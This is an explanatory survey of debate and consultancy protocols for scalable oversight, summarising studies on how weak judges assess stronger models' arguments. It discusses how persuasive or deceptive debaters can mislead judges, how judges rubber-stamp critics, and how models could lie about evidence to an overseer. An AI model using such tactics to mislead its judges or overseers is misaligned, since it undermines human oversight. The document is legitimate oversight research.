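The usual baseline for judged debate is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In debate, the judge hears both sides and the debaters can answer each other. In *double consultancy*, two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. If debate does better than double consultancy, the debaters' replies to each other have helped.

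*Training Language Models to Win Debates* trained a small Llama model to convince a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare two sides. But the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, which did not happen with the consultants. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the opponent, because the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without opposition.

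Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared the formats without any such training. They gave difficult exam questions to two strong models, here called experts, and kept 620 cases in which the experts had independently given different answers and exactly one was right. Weak judges then decided after one of three kinds of exchange:

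- **No interaction:** each expert argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments.
- **Fixed-side debate:** the experts read each other's arguments but had to keep defending their first answers.
- **Collaboration:** the experts looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and after each turn could keep their answer or adopt the other's.

The table shows the judges' average accuracy. Picking one of the two experts' answers at random would give 50 percent.

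| Experts | Stronger expert alone | No interaction | Fixed-side debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Judges did worse when the experts read and attacked each other's arguments than when the experts wrote separately. They did no better than chance after fixed-side debate. Collaboration did best overall, but it beat the stronger expert's own answers for only one of the two pairs.

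Capitulation also returns when the experts collaborate. They ended in agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore had almost no influence once the experts agreed, whether or not they were right. Jiang and colleagues' counts of each kind of move show how often an expert switched to its opponent's answer in a turn.

| Expert | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
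|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up right and wrong answers equally often, so its changes of mind gave almost no information about which answer was right. Kimi was nearly twice as likely to leave a wrong answer as a right one, which helps explain why collaboration worked better for the second pair. Whether debaters leave wrong answers more often than right ones determines both whether consensus debate helps and whether a judge should trust two experts who have come to agree.

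Whether collaboration or debate works better also depends on the strength of the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, collaboration beat fixed-side debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from a conflict that confuses a weaker one.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes assigned sides in a different way. Its critic reads the proposer's whole solution before deciding whether to agree, so it never gives a blind answer. Both then write two rounds of simultaneous rebuttals.

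Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) first tried a design with two proposers, each with its own solution. They explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they abandoned it because the judge scored each debater only on its own final answer, so the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other. Letting debaters read each other's work doesn't help if they gain nothing by responding to it.

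The experiments measure the judge's performance by *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right uses of the verdict}}{\text{all uses of the verdict} + \text{all cases that deserved it}}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. If 60.8 percent of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60.8 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, the average of 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

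The table shows how the judge's macro-F1 changes as the judge sees more of the debate. The second and fourth columns include later speeches, either from the proposer alone or from both debaters.

| Task, debaters and judge | Solution only | With proposer's defense | With critic's opening | With critic's opening and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen 122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
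| Code, gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen 35B and 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Math, Qwen 122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math, gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math, Qwen 35B and 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

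Rebuttals added little. On code with the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.846 after the critic's opening and 0.833 after the full debate. When debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, mostly because it led the judge to reject wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

How useful debate appears depends on the baseline. On math with the gpt-oss pair, debate clearly beat the proposer's one-sided defense (0.746 against 0.682), but the judge did about as well with the solution alone (0.750), so debate only made up for the harm done by the proposer's defense.

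#### Does the judge check the critic or follow it?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges* attributes debate's success to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims. A further test on code fits the first condition. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one raised the judge's score with the solution alone from 0.661 to 0.801. The score after the critic's opening stayed at about 0.847, so the stronger judge gained less from the critic.

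The evidence for checking is weaker. A review of transcripts found that the judges that benefited from debate worked through the problem themselves in 91 to 100 percent of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one. These figures cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judges did when the critic was wrong.

Other figures suggest judges often just followed the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although its prompt included an instruction to verify the solution itself. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which accounts for some of the drop. The judge and critic also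 came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

The critic's independence matters greatly if the judge follows the critic. When critics made mistakes, they more often approved a wrong solution than invented a flaw in a right one, especially on the logic puzzles. This looks like the anchoring seen in consensus debates, although the experiment can't show that reading the solution caused it. Researchers could test this by comparing these critics with critics that solve the problem themselves before reading the proposer's solution.

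A commenter on the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that the setup is a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 might favor debate because judges score higher on it when they use both verdicts about equally. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. On the second, they calculated that random verdicts with the same balance would produce a difference of only about 0.01 on code with the larger Qwen pair, compared with the observed 0.14. Ordinary accuracy in that test also rose by 7.6 points. So the measure doesn't explain the gain, but the result shows only that debate can help when models choose sides honestly.

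### When persuasion informs the judge

Judged debate rests on the hope that training debaters to persuade will also make the judge better informed. In consultancy, persuasiveness can rise while the judge's accuracy falls. Suppose a judge believes 70 percent of consultants who argue for the right answer and 50 percent of those who argue for the wrong one. If both kinds are equally common, consultants succeed 60 percent of the time and the judge is right 60 percent of the time. If better rhetoric raises the two shares to 85 and 75 percent, consultants succeed 80 percent of the time, but the judge's accuracy falls to 55 percent.

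In a debate between two copies of a model, one side has to lose, so a skill that helps both sides equally doesn't change which side wins. Greater skill makes the judge more accurate only if it helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the other.

Khan and colleagues found such an advantage. They made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew and judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The table shows accuracy with the most persuasive models.

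| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The task helps explain this result. The judge couldn't see the story, but a program marked which quotations really came from it. A debater with the right answer could usually find better evidence, and its opponent couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real. Irving and colleagues also stressed that debate only works if debaters can't lie about the evidence they reveal. In their first experiment, debaters showed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. This raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

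On a task with hidden evidence and verified quotations, Anthropic trained its debaters and judge together, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. But stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy, so the judge's training may explain most of the improvement. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so stronger debaters couldn't use their skill to refute a particular claim.

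When the judge can see all the evidence, debaters have fewer new facts to offer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate had smaller gains over consultancy on such tasks than on tasks where the judge lacked some of the evidence. Hidden profiles likewise differ from ordinary consensus debates in whether some participants have evidence that others lack.

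### Human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, people and AI models judged debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, answering at the same time in each round. Neither judges nor debaters had privileged access to the evidence. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

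Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

These results show that a debate that informs one judge can mislead another, but not that people are generally better than AI judges at following arguments. The AI judges started with far more knowledge of the topics, so they had less to learn and more correct answers that a debate could talk them out of. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold mistaken beliefs, a judge that kept its answer might only have been following instructions.

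The researchers also had several judges decide together. Among people, independent voting raised group accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus instead, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. For panels that started with a correct majority, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

In panels of three copies of the same model that didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, a lone judge gave up a right answer 18.7 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8 percent of the time. Letting the judges confer can therefore reintroduce capitulation even if a designer keeps the debaters apart.

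### Should a debater defend an answer it thinks is wrong?

When designers assign sides, one debater must argue for a false answer, perhaps knowing that it is false. Critics object that this debater has nothing useful to tell the judge, and that half of what the judge reads is misleading by design. The judge's accuracy may also overstate how well debate works. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs and sometimes refuse to defend wrong answers. A judge may then spot the truth because the debater defending the false answer lies badly, and would lose that advantage with a model that lies well.

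Defenders of assigned sides can reply that the judge learns from the whole exchange. If a capable opponent with a strong incentive to find a flaw in an answer raises only weak objections, that is evidence for the answer. Assigned sides also ensure that one model looks for a flaw when both would otherwise agree. The critics that were free to agree erred mainly by approving wrong solutions, which an assigned opponent would have had to challenge.

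Sudhir and colleagues argue that a protocol can make a judge accurate without providing any oversight. They imagine one in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 percent of the time on a sample of their math questions, so a weak judge would be very accurate under this protocol. But the judge would believe a dishonest model just as readily. Testing arguments for the wrong answer shows how well the judge would cope with a model trying to mislead it.

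This reply assumes that the judge can tell a strong objection from a weak one. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, experts defended answers they had originally chosen themselves, yet weak judges still did no better than chance after fixed-side debate. Sparing the experts from forced dishonesty was not enough to make their arguments informative. A designer who wants a one-time answer from models that already try to be honest has little reason to make one of them defend a falsehood. But training or supervising a model that might deceive its judge also requires knowing how well the judge can resist the best case for the wrong answer.
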